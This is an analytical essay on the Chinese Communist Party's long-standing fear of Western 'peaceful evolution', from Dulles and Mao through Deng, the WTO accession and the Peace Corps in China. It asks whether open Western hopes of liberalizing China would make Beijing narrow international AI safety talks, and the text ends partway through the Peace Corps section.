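# Chinese fear of "peaceful evolution" and the scope of AI safety talks

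## What "peaceful evolution" means and why it might limit AI talks

Peaceful evolution (*heping yanbian*) is the Chinese Communist Party's name for a Western strategy of ending socialist rule by gradual, non-military means. Party leaders have warned against it on and off since the 1950s, and at various times they have counted trade, exchanges and diplomatic talks among its methods. Some Western supporters of cooperation with China do hope for something similar. They expect that working together on a narrow problem will build contacts and habits that eventually make China's political system more liberal. If they say so openly, Beijing might respond by keeping talks on AI safety narrow or by refusing them.

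AI safety talks are about preventing serious harm from AI, such as loss of control over a system, accidents, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. The Party's fear of peaceful evolution could plausibly extend to these talks, even though their subjects seem to have little to do with how it governs China. The work requires regular contact between experts and some exchange of information about what companies are building, and a Party that worries about subversion watches both. The text that AI systems produce is also already a political matter in China, where rules in force since August 2023 require providers of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

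### What Dulles said

The fear of "peaceful evolution" is slightly older than the term. In August 1949, with the Communists close to winning the civil war, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson published a large collection of documents on American policy in China. In the covering letter, he wrote that he hoped China's "democratic individualism" would reassert itself and the country would throw off its foreign yoke, by which he meant communism. Mao Zedong and his secretary Hu Qiaomu answered with five essays under Mao's name. According to *Maoist Echoes*, a blog essay on those replies from The Scholar's Stage, Acheson's critics at home saw this hope as wishful thinking, but Mao took it far more seriously. Mao considered Acheson an enemy but saw the danger in Chinese people who might listen to him, so he addressed readers who still thought well of the United States and told them to cast away their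 illusions.

John Foster Dulles made this hope more definite at his confirmation hearing for Secretary of State in January 1953. The committee's chairman asked him what he wanted in place of containment, the policy of holding communism within its existing borders. Dulles (1953), in *Statement on Liberation Policy*, answered that the peoples under Soviet domination ought to be free and that this could come about "by processes short of war". He meant moral pressure, propaganda and using opportunities as they arose, and he ruled out provoking revolts that would end in a massacre. His only example was Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow under Tito but, he admitted, was still despotic in many ways. So his clearest wish for China in 1953 was that it leave the Soviet camp, and he did not say what kind of government it should have afterwards.

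Dulles did so four years later, in a speech in San Francisco on 28 June 1957. That speech, the U.S. State Department's *Our Policies Toward Communism in China* (1957), contains the clearest statement of a transformative aim, meaning a hope or intention to liberalize China's political system. Dulles called Communist rule in China "a passing and not a perpetual phase" and said Americans owed it to themselves and to the Chinese people to do all they could to contribute to that passing. This was more than a private opinion. President Eisenhower had read and approved the draft, NBC televised the speech live, and the department cabled 64 diplomatic posts to stress its importance.

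One passage in the same speech fits badly with how the Party later interpreted Dulles. He considered whether diplomatic recognition, trade or cultural exchange, separately or together, might improve matters inside China. He concluded that they would not, and that they would probably have the opposite effect there from the one Americans hoped for. The United States had neither trade nor cultural relations with China, and he added that it would have had them if he had believed they would hasten the end of Communist rule.

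Dulles explained how he thought the change would come in a December 1958 speech to the California State Chamber of Commerce, which Time magazine excerpted. He argued that a communist state cannot become a modern industrial one without educating its people, and that educated people see through Marxism and resist conformity. They also want more consumer goods. He thought such pressures "bound to alter the character of the Communist regimes", especially if the free world denied those regimes any great success abroad. He therefore saw denying them success as more than defence, since it "accelerates the evolution" of their policies towards the welfare of their own people.

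That is a theory of containing a regime while its own modernization wears it down, and it requires very little contact. The association with trade, exchange programmes and friendly talks, which makes peaceful evolution relevant to AI, comes more from the Party's interpretation and later Western policy than from Dulles himself.

### How Mao read him

Mao followed Dulles closely. In November 1958 he told a group of regional officials that Dulles was a man of schemes who actually steered American policy, and that one had to read his speeches word by word with an English dictionary. He wanted provincial Party committees to assign staff to read *Cankao ziliao*, an internal digest of the foreign press that he read every day.

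These details come from Bo Yibo, a finance minister under Mao and later one of the most powerful Party elders. *Memoirs, Chinese Finance Minister Bo Yibo, Excerpt on Preventing 'Peaceful Evolution'* (Bo, 1991) also gives the fullest account of the meeting at which Mao first set out the danger to his colleagues. Mao met a small group, including Premier Zhou Enlai, in Hangzhou in November 1959. Dulles had died that May, but the group studied his words as a guide to what Washington was still doing.

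Before the meeting, Mao asked his secretary, Lin Ke, to find what Dulles had said about peaceful evolution. Lin picked three texts: the December 1958 speech in California, testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 28 January 1959, and "The Role of Law in Peace", a speech to the New York State Bar Association three days later. Mao, who had already read all three, reread them, told Lin what he thought, and had him write a short commentary to introduce each. Lin then circulated the set to the participants.

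In the first commentary, Lin wrote that the United States had not given up its policy of force and was adding to it a strategy of "infiltration and subversion". In the second, he wrote that Washington was trying to restore capitalism in the Soviet Union by corrupting it, after failing to do so by war. The commentary on Dulles's New York speech bears most on later offers of cooperation, because that speech was about law. Dulles proposed that states replace force with justice and law. He also said that giving up force did not mean keeping the status quo, and that change would come peacefully.

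Mao took up the second remark at a meeting on 12 November. "Change whom peacefully?" he asked, to laughter. He answered that Dulles meant countries like China, and said Washington "wants to keep its order and change our system". He thought the talk of law and justice was a more deceptive tactic, which the Americans had adopted because the growing strength of the socialist countries made them afraid to start a world war.

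Mao may have misread the speech. Lawyers of Dulles's generation commonly used "peaceful change" to mean revising treaties and borders without war, and Dulles had published a book on the subject, *War, Peace and Change*, in 1939. But as Secretary of State he had also said that he wanted communist rule in China to pass, and anyone who knows that will hear the word "change" differently. Mao interpreted Dulles's appeal to common rules in light of those other statements, and took it as further evidence of bad intent. This ought to concern people who organize AI talks, because their own appeals to common rules could be read the same way.

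The historian Qiang Zhai, who translated Bo's account for the Cold War International History Project's *The Cold War in Asia* (1995), warns about its reliability. Bo was still an active politician when he wrote it, and Zhai calls him "not a disinterested writer", whose conclusions follow the Party's official verdict on its own history. Bo did have access to the Party's central archives, and he reports statements by Mao that were unavailable anywhere else, which makes the memoir valuable but hard to check. The claims Zhai could check vary in accuracy. For example, Bo writes that Khrushchev vehemently attacked China's policies at his Camp David talks with Eisenhower in September 1959, but the American records show Khrushchev defending China's position on Taiwan.

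Bo also quotes Dulles as saying that Chinese communism is in "fatal danger", that it is a fading phenomenon, and that the United States and its allies must make every effort to help it disappear and bring freedom to all of China by peaceful means. Bo gives no date or place, and Zhai could not identify the speech. Part of the quotation resembles the San Francisco speech of 1957, which calls communism a passing phase and speaks of a duty to contribute to its passing. Translation into Chinese and back could account for much of the difference in wording, but the 1957 speech has no counterpart to the clause about peaceful means. Perhaps Bo or his researchers combined several statements.

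The digital archive that hosts the translation dates the memoir to 1991, but Zhai took the passage from the second volume, which appeared in 1993. Both dates fall soon after 1989, when the Party was again campaigning against peaceful evolution and could use evidence that Mao had foreseen it. Mao's exact words, including the best-known ones, therefore reach us through one witness with a stake in the story. This doesn't cast doubt on the Hangzhou meeting itself, and the two most important Dulles texts survive independently in English.

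### How the term spread

In Mao's time, peaceful evolution was seen as a slow danger. According to Bo, Dulles placed his hopes on the third and fourth generations in socialist countries, who would grow up without the revolution's convictions. "Revisionism", the Party's term for abandoning Marxism while claiming to uphold it, described much the same danger, and Mao thought the Soviet Union under Khrushchev showed how it would happen.

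A glossary entry from the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Chinese political texts, traces the later use of "peaceful evolution". The phrase revived strongly after the fall of the Berlin Wall and the massacre around Tiananmen Square in 1989, when Deng Xiaoping accused the United States and its allies of waging a world war "without smoke or gunpowder". More recently, officials and the scholars close to them have tended to use other terms. One is "colour revolution", a mass protest that topples a government, as in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004. Beijing attributes such protests to foreign support. Another is "political security", the official term for the safety of Party rule and the socialist system. In the Center's view, the perceived danger has stayed remarkably constant under all three names.

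The danger seems to be the same under each name, but the change of vocabulary matters. A colour revolution is fast and happens in the street, so an official who fears one looks for organizers, funders and networks. "Political security" is broader. It refers to what the Party wants to protect without specifying an attacker, so an official can invoke it over a data-sharing clause or a chatbot's answers without alleging a foreign plot. This last term probably matters most for AI talks, because a Chinese negotiator can act on the fear without mentioning "peaceful evolution".

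The term is used so broadly that critics could say it explains nothing. Russell Ong, a scholar of Chinese security policy, wrote his 1999 doctoral thesis on the threats that Beijing perceived after the Soviet collapse. In his later book of the same title, *China's Security Interests in the Post-Cold War Era*, he calls the typical Chinese usage "vague and all embracing". He notes that it ranges from conspiracies by the supposed plotters of 1989 to all cultural, social and economic exchange with the outside world.

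Ong's criticism matters in practice because, if every exchange counts as peaceful evolution, a Chinese official can apply the label to any proposal he dislikes. Its use in a speech is therefore weak evidence of why Beijing rejected something. Showing that a Western statement openly hoping for peaceful evolution made a difference requires more specific evidence, such as a Chinese official citing the statement or a clause disappearing after it was made.

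### The same process from two sides

Western scholars describe a similar process in friendlier terms. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist working in Britain, set out the theory of functionalism in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He argued that states which cannot agree on politics can still run practical tasks together, such as shipping, aviation or disease control, and that wider agreement would grow as these shared tasks multiplied. The American political scientist Ernst Haas reworked the theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six states had pooled control of their coal and steel industries. He argued that joint control created problems the members could solve only by cooperating in neighbouring fields, and that firms, unions and parties began to take their demands to the common institutions instead of their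 own governments. Haas called the spread from one field to the next spillover. He never thought it automatic, and by the mid-1970s, after national governments had repeatedly stopped it, he had lost much of his confidence in the theory.

A Party official would expect the same steps as the hopeful scholar but would not welcome the result. Experts meet on a technical question and come to trust each other, and some of them acquire a stake in continuing the contact. They go home and argue for more of it, on more subjects, eventually including political ones. Haas counts it as a success when a trade union starts looking beyond its own national government. The Party, which has warned since 1949 about citizens with illusions regarding the United States, sees a Chinese scientist who starts looking abroad as a danger. Peaceful evolution is also by definition somebody's strategy, whereas spillover can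 happen without anyone planning it.

The step from technical cooperation to political liberalization has weaker support than Westerners who hope for it sometimes assume. Mitrany and Haas were writing about relations between states, and neither promised that technical cooperation would liberalize a one-party system. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community were already democracies when it began. Mitrany's scheme had some appeal because it let governments with different ideologies work together without changing those ideologies. A person can therefore hope that talks on AI accidents will lead to talks on military AI, a modest form of spillover, without wishing for any change in who rules China, though Beijing may not see the difference.

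### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that when someone on the Western side openly hopes that cooperation will change China's political system, Beijing notices and thinks it more likely that the other side is seeking such change. It then accepts less cooperation than it otherwise would have. It may refuse to take part, or it may narrow the cooperation by limiting the topics, participants or publicity to keep it from reaching domestic politics.

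Any step in this chain could fail. A blog post may never reach anyone who matters, or an official may read it and learn nothing new. Beijing may also grow more suspicious but go ahead with the talks anyway because it wants what they offer. The record of the 1950s supports the first step well, at least for a Secretary of State, because Mao read Dulles and built an argument on his wording. It offers much less evidence for the other two steps.

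One reason for doubt is that Beijing may assume Western governments want to change China's political system, whatever they say. The Center for Strategic Translation reports that Party leaders, in Mao's day and now, have seen Western powers as inherently averse to any great power that is not liberal and capitalist. If so, an open statement of that hope adds almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a Western government with this aim is three times as likely to voice the hope as one without it. An observer who thought the aim 50 per cent likely would raise that to 75 per cent on hearing the hope, while one who was already 95 per cent sure would rise only to about 98. If this explanation is right, Beijing would be just as guarded with partners who never mention Chinese politics.

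But Mao did collect quotations, and he told the Hangzhou meeting that the Party should expose the Americans persuasively, with facts, which suggests that he had an audience to convince. Foreign statements could therefore affect cooperation even if the top leaders made up their minds long ago. When foreigners say they intend to transform the country, officials who oppose a given form of cooperation can cite the statement against those who support it, and this can change the outcome without changing what the leader believes.

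The dates in Bo's account suggest a different explanation, that the fear is mainly a tool of domestic politics. Bo writes that Mao knew of Dulles's 1953 remarks but did not raise the issue then, when the economy was growing and the Party was secure. By the time he raised it in 1959, the Soviet Union had denounced Stalin, Hungary had revolted, the alliance with Moscow was failing, and Defence Minister Peng Dehuai had criticized the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous drive for rapid industrialization and collective farming. Within months Mao told a visiting Danish communist that China had its own revisionists, Peng and seven others on the 192-member Central Committee. Dulles had been saying roughly the same thing throughout, but Mao now needed an explanation for trouble at home.

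Zhai's introduction for the Cold War International History Project lends this some support. It describes Mao in 1958 and 1959 as increasingly preoccupied with death and succession, and afraid that the system he had made would betray him. But Zhai also sees influence in the other direction, and treats the episode as a clear case of foreign events shaping Chinese domestic politics, leading eventually to the Cultural Revolution of 1966. A leader can both believe in a threat and find it useful. But if Chinese leaders issue the warnings mainly because they are useful, the warnings should rise and fall with unrest and leadership struggles in China, and Western silence would achieve very little.

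The remaining possibility is that technological and military rivalry, rather than ideology, narrows the talks. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and neither government wants to show the other how capable its best systems are or how its armed forces use them. Two liberal democracies in the same competition might also keep their talks short and general.

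Rivalry and the fear of subversion should limit talks in different ways. A government guarding secrets withholds technical detail and anything military. Its rival does the same, so the limits should be fairly symmetrical. They should also ease when the partner is a country with no frontier AI companies and no dispute in the Pacific. A government guarding against political change will object to references to human rights or democracy, the presence of independent organizations, unsupervised contact with students and young researchers, and publicity inside China. It will raise these objections even with a small, harmless country. Both motives can operate in one negotiation, and telling them apart requires looking at which clauses were dropped.

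Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing several episodes, from trade in the 1990s to the AI talks of 2026. The comparison should cover, for each episode, what the other side said about China's politics, how Beijing responded, and what Beijing then accepted or rejected. What Beijing accepted or rejected should count most, because the Party has often denounced agreements and then signed them. The order of events also matters, because a Western statement made after a Chinese refusal cannot have caused that refusal.

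The 1950s are a poor test because there was so little cooperation for Mao to narrow. Washington was the side refusing trade, recognition and exchanges. The one hint about Beijing's behaviour comes from Dulles's 1957 speech, in which he complained that the Chinese Communists were "eager to develop" cultural exchanges with the United States. He was justifying his own refusal and may have exaggerated. If he was right, Beijing wanted those exchanges even though a US Secretary of State had begun talking openly of liberation by peaceful means more than four years earlier.

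## Trade and the World Trade Organization, 1989 to 2001

In the 1950s the United States refused to trade with China. By the 1990s it wanted to, and its presidents said publicly that trade would make China freer. The Party now faced what it had long warned about, a foreign government offering cooperation that it openly hoped would bring political change. But China needed foreign investment, technology and customers to keep its economy growing.

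### The campaign after June 1989

The Chinese army ended the protests around Tiananmen Square on 3 and 4 June 1989 by firing into crowds, killing at least several hundred people. Deng Xiaoping, who still made the Party's final decisions, partly blamed foreigners for them. He said the people behind the protests wanted to turn China into "a totally Western-dependent bourgeois republic", as China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* recounts.

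In November 1989, Deng told Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, that the West was waging a world war without gunsmoke to turn socialist countries capitalist (Deng 1989, *We Must Adhere To Socialism and Prevent Peaceful Evolution Towards Capitalism*). As examples of Western hostility, he cited the sanctions that the Group of Seven rich democracies had imposed after the crackdown and their criticism of China over human rights. He did not mention trade. He conceded that the trouble in Eastern Europe had started from inside, and that China's leaders were partly to blame for the trouble in China. Two general secretaries of the Party had fallen, he said, because they failed to deal with "bourgeois liberalization", the Party's term for the spread of Western liberal ideas.

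Three weeks earlier, Deng had made a similar accusation to Richard Nixon, telling him that the United States had been deeply involved in the protests. In the same conversation, he said that American merchants were welcome to carry on trading, and that this could help both countries put the past behind them. Cai (2021) quotes both remarks in *China-US Relations in the Eyes of the Chinese Communist Party*. Cai Xia taught for many years at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and later broke with the Party.

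China Heritage's *Spectres & Souls* argues that Deng blamed foreigners to avoid responsibility for the economic failures of 1988 and for the corruption that had angered the protesters. Cai thinks Deng sincerely misjudged the American role, but also that the accusation helped him quiet discontent over the shootings. Deng could have both believed the accusation and used it politically, as with Mao in 1959.

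Whatever Deng believed, the Party built a large campaign on the accusation. According to Cai, the Party told officials that if it fell, they could lose their jobs, freedom or lives, and cited the execution of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and his wife as the example. It also had research institutes study why other communist governments had collapsed. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a three-part article called "On Peaceful Evolution".

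The press took a harsher tone in 1991. On 5 June *People's Daily* published a long article by Duan Ruofei on preventing peaceful evolution. According to the encyclopedia article *Socialism or Capitalism*, Duan's article revived Mao's language of class struggle. On 16 August the newspaper called for "a Great Wall of Steel against Peaceful Evolution". Three days later hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power and failed, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

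### The argument that trade was the channel

Some of the Party's most senior figures concluded that China's economic opening was itself the danger. Chen Yun, a veteran economic planner, wanted to allow markets only inside a central plan, like a bird in a cage. ChinaFile's *Deng's Last Campaign*, a 1992 essay by the historian Roderick MacFarquhar, describes him as convinced that capitalist practices and foreign influence were undermining Communist rule. The Party's official formula made economic development the one central task. Chen's follower Deng Liqun, an ideologue unrelated to Deng Xiaoping, proposed adding a second, the class struggle against peaceful evolution.

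Conservatives reasoned, plausibly, that private firms would create interest groups outside the Party's control, and that these groups would want a say in politics. In April 1991 the journal *Contemporary Thought* argued that people who stopped asking whether a reform was socialist or capitalist had gone on to advocate privatization, then a multi-party system and pluralism in ideas. The special economic zones, which Beijing had set up from 1979 to attract foreign investors with favourable rules, looked like the place where this would begin. The best known, Shenzhen, lay on the border with Hong Kong. According to ChinaFile, it reminded conservatives of the treaty ports through which opium had once entered China. The authorities had built an 86-kilometre fence between Shenzhen and the rest of the country.

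If this view had prevailed, Beijing would have had a reason to refuse trade regardless of what foreigners said about it. Deng Xiaoping set out to defeat this view. He had given up his last formal post in November 1989, but in January 1992, aged 87, he took a train south with his family on what became known as his Southern Tour. He visited the special zones of Shenzhen and Zhuhai, as well as Shanghai, and talked to local officials on the way.

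In the published version of these talks, Deng (1992) called it a "Left" error to think that the danger of peaceful evolution came chiefly from the economy. The charge was serious because the Party used "Left" in quotation marks for the kind of dogmatism that had led to Mao's disasters. Deng pointed out that foreign-invested firms made up only a quarter of Shenzhen's economy. They paid taxes and wages, and the Chinese learned technology and management from them. If an experiment such as a stock market went badly, he said, the government could close it. China had large state companies to rely on and, he added, "political power is in our hands".

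He also thought slow growth was the greater political risk, because people would compare China with its faster-growing neighbours and ask why it was behind. In his view, the Party had survived June 1989 only because a decade of reform had raised living standards.

In the same talks, Deng warned that "imperialists" were placing their hopes for peaceful evolution on the generations after his, much as Mao had said of Dulles. But he expected any trouble to arise inside the Communist Party, so his remedies were political education and the careful selection of leaders. He had once said that the struggle against bourgeois liberalization would last twenty years, and he now expected it to take longer. This view allowed the Party to do business with foreigners who wished to change it, provided that it kept control of appointments, schools and the press.

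### Why Deng won

The conservatives controlled the propaganda departments, and at first they kept Deng's words out of the national press. His remarks took a month to appear in an internal document, according to ChinaFile, and another month to reach *People's Daily* and national television.

According to Jonathan Chatwin's book *The Southern Tour*, local officials were decisive. Cunningham (2024), reviewing the book in *Move Fast and Break Things*, quotes Chatwin on how provincial and city officials flooded Beijing with letters and cables once word of Deng's talks got out. They wanted the freedom to do what Deng was recommending. Chatwin also warns against giving Deng too much credit, since other leaders were already calling for reform of state companies.

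Fewsmith (2012), in *Epilogue*, attributes the return to reform to the conservatives' inability to come up with a workable economic policy. Economic growth rose from only 3.9 per cent in 1990 to 14.3 per cent in 1992. Jiang Zemin, the general secretary, had at first leaned towards the conservatives, according to Cai, but Deng warned that anyone who opposed reform would lose his post. In October 1992 Jiang told the Party's Fourteenth Congress that China would build a "socialist market economy".

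Deng won because growth was popular with officials and looked necessary for the Party's survival, not because of trust in the West. He made no concessions to political liberals. When reformist intellectuals took advantage of his tour to publish a book attacking the "Left", the propaganda department suppressed it. That July a court sentenced Bao Tong, the chief aide of the fallen general secretary Zhao Ziyang, to seven years in prison. According to ChinaFile, other leaders had been ready to settle the case inside the Party, but Deng's office insisted on punishment.

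### Conditions in 1993, hopes in 2000

American presidents had begun to connect trade with political change well before the debate over the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules of trade between its members. At Yale in May 1991, President George H. W. Bush defended normal trade with China partly by arguing that no country could import foreign goods and keep foreign ideas out. Under US law, the president had to renew China's ordinary tariff rates every year, and Congress could try to block the renewal.

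At first, Bill Clinton tried to use this annual decision as leverage. In May 1993 he ordered that the next year's renewal depend on progress in human rights, including the treatment of prisoners and access for foreign radio and television broadcasts. Beijing released some prisoners but refused to accept that trade should depend on human rights. Police detained dissidents around the time Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in March 1994 to press the American case, and two months later Clinton dropped the conditions.

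By 2000 Clinton was asking Congress to give up the annual decision on China's trade status. China had been trying to join the world trading system since 1986, and in November 1999 it had agreed terms with Washington. Congress could not block its entry, but American companies would get the full benefit only if Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations, meaning ordinary tariff rates without a yearly review. Clinton (2000) explained in *Message to the Congress* that the change would take effect only once China had joined.

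Clinton made the main case for the bill at Johns Hopkins University on 8 March 2000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* calls the speech the clearest version of his theory that economic integration would bring political change. Clinton said that by joining the WTO, China was agreeing to import "one of democracy's most cherished values, economic freedom" (*Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, 2000). He expected people who could realize their dreams to "demand a greater say".

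Clinton expected trade to change China in much the same way that the Party's conservatives had feared. State companies had housed their workers, schooled their children and run their clinics, which gave the Party much of its power. He argued that competition from imports would shrink those companies and leave the government with fewer ways to control people's lives. He expected the internet to weaken that control further. He acknowledged that China was trying to control the internet, but compared the effort to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He took the attempt as proof that the changes were real and threatened the existing order.

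A Chinese official reading this had some reason to discount it. Clinton needed votes from members of Congress who objected to rewarding a government that jailed dissidents, so he would have been tempted to promise political change whether or not he was working for it. He was also less sure that change would come than his strongest lines suggest. He said that membership did not guarantee political reform, and a week earlier he had told employees of an internet company that nobody knew what China would be like in twenty years, according to USINFO's *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000). He also argued that a refusal would confirm what many Chinese feared, that America did not want their country to have a respected place in the world.

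Beijing's clearest public objection was to parts of the trade bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2000. The bill also set up a commission of members of Congress and officials to monitor human rights and the rule of law in China. Chinese spokesmen welcomed the vote but protested that these provisions interfered in China's internal affairs. Clinton signed the bill in October with the commission intact, and China still went ahead with joining the WTO.

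Chinese leaders' reaction to Clinton's predictions is harder to establish. Cai quotes the Johns Hopkins speech as an example of American naivety and does not mention alarm among her colleagues in that passage. But she was writing twenty years later to persuade Americans that their policy had failed, so her essay is weak evidence of how the leadership reacted in 2000.

In both 1993 and 2000, Washington said that it wanted China to become freer. In 1993 it made trade depend on specific changes, and Beijing refused. In 2000 it asked for no political change in return for trade, and Beijing accepted the deal even though Washington still hoped trade would make China freer. An official protecting the Party's rule could see that hope as very different from a demand, because he didn't have to fulfill it and could try to prove it wrong.

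### The limits Beijing kept

China joined the World Trade Organization on 11 December 2001. It had agreed to cut many tariffs by half or more within five years and to let an international panel judge disputes over its trade policy. It did not open its political system, and many of the controls it kept predated the trade deal.

In August 1994 the Central Committee issued new guidelines on patriotic and moral education in schools, which the South China Morning Post called the biggest ideological campaign of the decade and linked to fear of Western "infiltration". Publishing rules of January 1997 required every publishing house to have an officially approved sponsor, so private citizens could not start one on their own. From February 1996 all internet traffic to and from other countries had to pass through state-approved gateways. At the end of 1997 the police ministry banned using the internet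 to incite people to overthrow the government or the socialist system.

In June 1998, activists in the eastern city of Hangzhou tried to register the China Democracy Party, the clearest test of whether China would allow independent parties. They chose the day Clinton arrived for a state visit. That December, courts sentenced three of its leaders, Xu Wenli, Qin Yongmin and Wang Youcai, to between 11 and 13 years in prison. The Communist Party would surely have suppressed an opposition party with or without a trade deal. It also needed no foreign encouragement to ban Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in July 1999, three months after about ten thousand followers gathered outside the leadership's compound in Beijing.

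Clinton's 2000 speech cannot have caused any of these measures, since they all came before it. The broader American hope may still have contributed. Presidents had been expressing it throughout the decade, so the dates alone cannot show what Beijing would have done without it.

On 1 September 1993 Rupert Murdoch, whose company had just bought control of the Asian satellite broadcaster Star TV, said in a speech in London that advances in telecommunications had proved "an unambiguous threat to totalitarian regimes everywhere". On 5 October Premier Li Peng signed an order that barred most Chinese households from installing satellite dishes. Bruce Dover, who later worked for Murdoch in Beijing, writes in *Rupert's Adventures in China* (2008) that the speech had infuriated Li. China had restricted the reception of foreign satellite channels since 1990, and dishes were spreading fast, so it might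 have tightened the rules anyway. But the order came within five weeks of the speech and hurt Murdoch's business.

Murdoch spent years trying to repair the damage. In 1994 Star dropped BBC news from the signal that reached China, and in December 2001 the authorities let Star offer an entertainment channel to viewers in part of Guangdong province. In this case, Murdoch probably did lose access because of his open statement, and the access he eventually regained did not include news.

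It is harder to tell whether the rules that followed Clinton's speech were a response to it. On 25 September 2000 the government issued regulations on telecommunications and on internet services. Commercial websites now needed a licence, and service providers had to keep records of users' activity for 60 days. In November it barred websites that did not belong to official news organizations from publishing their own reporting. The list of forbidden content largely repeated the police rules of 1997. By Clinton's own figures, the number of internet addresses in China had more than quadrupled in a year, from 2 million to 9 million. A government that already censored newspapers would have wanted to regulate a medium growing that fast regardless of what Americans said about it, though the timing could suggest a response to Clinton's joke about Jell-O.

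Other rules were clearly a response to the trade deal, because they set out how far foreign companies could go under it. On the day China joined the WTO, the government issued regulations that let foreigners own up to half of a company offering internet services, with a Chinese partner holding the rest. Two weeks later it revised the publishing rules to let foreign investors help distribute books and newspapers, as China had promised, but they still could not publish them. China also agreed to admit 20 foreign films a year and give the studios a share of ticket sales, while its censors kept the right to choose the films. In these cases Beijing did narrow cooperation, opening the commercial part of an industry but not the part that dealt with political content. It would have needed a similar limit even with a partner who never spoke of democracy, since its censorship rules applied to everyone.

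### How far the American hope mattered

China joined the WTO despite open talk of political change. This is limited evidence against the strong form of the claim, that such talk makes Beijing refuse to take part, because membership was worth so much that Beijing had reason to accept it even from a partner it distrusted. The same suspicion could matter more where the benefits are smaller or less certain.

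The evidence that the hope encouraged barriers is at most suggestive. The satellite ban supports it, and the Party's education campaigns explicitly answered perceived Western infiltration. But most of the controls either predate the trade campaign or have an obvious domestic cause. The Party was also guarding against much more than anything Clinton said, since Deng had told officials in 1992 to expect attempts at peaceful evolution for generations. If Clinton had talked only about tariffs in March 2000, the rules of that autumn would probably have been much the same.

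His words might still have helped Chinese opponents of the deal, who could cite them as proof that trade was a political weapon, but by 2001 these opponents were in a poor position to use them. That July, Jiang Zemin proposed letting private business owners join the Party, and Deng Liqun and other veterans attacked the idea. Within weeks the leadership closed *Zhenli de Zhuiqiu* ("The Pursuit of Truth") and *Zhongliu* ("Midstream"), the two magazines where the orthodox left had mostly published. China joined the WTO four months later.

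## Volunteers, legal aid and foreign NGOs, 1988 to 2020

Trade brought foreigners into contact mainly with Chinese companies and officials. Volunteer teachers, legal advisers and charities worked with students, lawyers and villagers, so the Party had more reason to fear peaceful evolution from them. It also had less to lose by turning them away, because China needed foreign markets far more than it needed American teachers.

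### The Peace Corps under another name

The Peace Corps is a US government agency that has sent American volunteers abroad since 1961. One of its official goals is to help other peoples understand Americans better. Chinese radio used to denounce its volunteers in Asia as CIA agents, according to *Suspect no longer, the Peace Corps gears up for China*, a June 1988 article in The Christian Science Monitor.

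American officials first discussed a Peace Corps programme in China in January 1979, days after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. The China Project's *The inside story of the Peace Corps in China* (2021) reports that Chinese education officials were interested but diplomats hesitated. Han Xu, who handled American affairs at the Foreign Ministry, said the name "Peace Corps" had bad associations and would have to change before Beijing could seriously consider the idea. An American go-between suggested a different Chinese name, such as "Modernization Corps". On the night of Ronald Reagan's re-election in November 1984, a Chinese official told an American diplomat in Beijing that talks could begin.

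In Washington in March 1988, Foreign Minister Wu Xueqian announced an agreement in principle on a Peace Corps programme in China, and an exchange of letters followed a year later. In China the programme was called the US–China Friendship Volunteers. Han said the name was changed because Chinese propaganda had ruined the reputation of the name "Peace Corps". The Chinese for Peace Corps, *heping dui*, also begins with the same word as *heping yanbian* ("peaceful evolution"), but Han did not give that as the reason. The new name let officials accept volunteers whom their government had called spies.

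Jon Keeton, who led the American negotiators in Beijing in August 1988, remembers the first discussions as difficult. He says the mood changed when he talked about the "friends of China", Americans who knew the country well, many of them missionaries' children. He said they were dying and asked who would take their place. By this account, the volunteers were coming to learn about China, a much less threatening purpose than teaching the Chinese about America. This may have reassured the Chinese, but Keeton is the only witness, and Wu had announced the agreement in principle five months earlier.

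The first Peace Corps volunteers for China were already training in Washington when the army fired on protesters in June 1989. The new American ambassador, James Lilley, listed delaying the programme as a possible sanction. The State Department disagreed. In an internal memo, it called the Peace Corps a "powerful tool to bring change in China" that it wanted to keep in reserve. On 23 June, Beijing itself postponed the programme.

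Chinese leaders presumably never saw the memo, but they could have heard much the same from Senator Patrick Leahy. Two days after the shootings, he said the Peace Corps could now matter more to China than a few months before. The order of events fits the claim that Beijing refuses cooperation when foreigners openly hope for change in China, but it supports the claim only weakly, because the Party was already blaming foreigners for the protests. It would probably not have welcomed young Americans onto its campuses that August even if Leahy had said nothing.

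President Bush's officials kept asking China to accept Peace Corps volunteers, and 18 arrived in Sichuan province in June 1993. According to a Peace Corps handbook for later volunteers (2009), the Chinese regarded this group as a two-year experiment. In May 1993, Clinton had made China's trade status depend on human rights progress. Beijing therefore let the volunteers in while Washington was openly demanding political concessions, which is some evidence against the claim.

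### Living with the volunteers

The two governments did not sign a full agreement until 29 June 1998, during Clinton's visit. By then Beijing was experienced in limiting what the volunteers could do. They taught English, mostly to future schoolteachers. An environmental education programme began in the early 2000s and ended in 2006. The volunteers worked in Sichuan and Chongqing, which became a separate municipality in 1997, and later in Guizhou and Gansu.

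Beijing was only partly responsible for the choice of region. The Peace Corps wanted to help poor inland areas, and the American side hoped that officials in distant Sichuan would face less political interference from the capital. Sichuan was also Deng Xiaoping's home province. The limits on daily contact were more clearly political. The Peace Corps Office of Inspector General's *Final Report on the Program Evaluation of Peace Corps/China* (2012) describes a 2001 inspection that found Chinese officials closely watched volunteers' lessons and rarely let them organize anything outside class. Colleges warned students and staff against becoming close to the volunteers. In the 1990s, the Chinese side housed volunteers with other foreigners to reduce their contact with local people.

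The need to protect secrets does little to explain why a government would keep an English teacher away from his students, but Chinese officials did have some concern about secrets. In *The Peace Corps Breaks Ties with China*, Hessler (2020) writes about teaching in Fuling, a remote city on the Yangtze, from 1996. A well-connected Party contact later told him that officials had first planned to send volunteers to a different city, but worried that it was too close to the Three Gorges Dam, then under construction.

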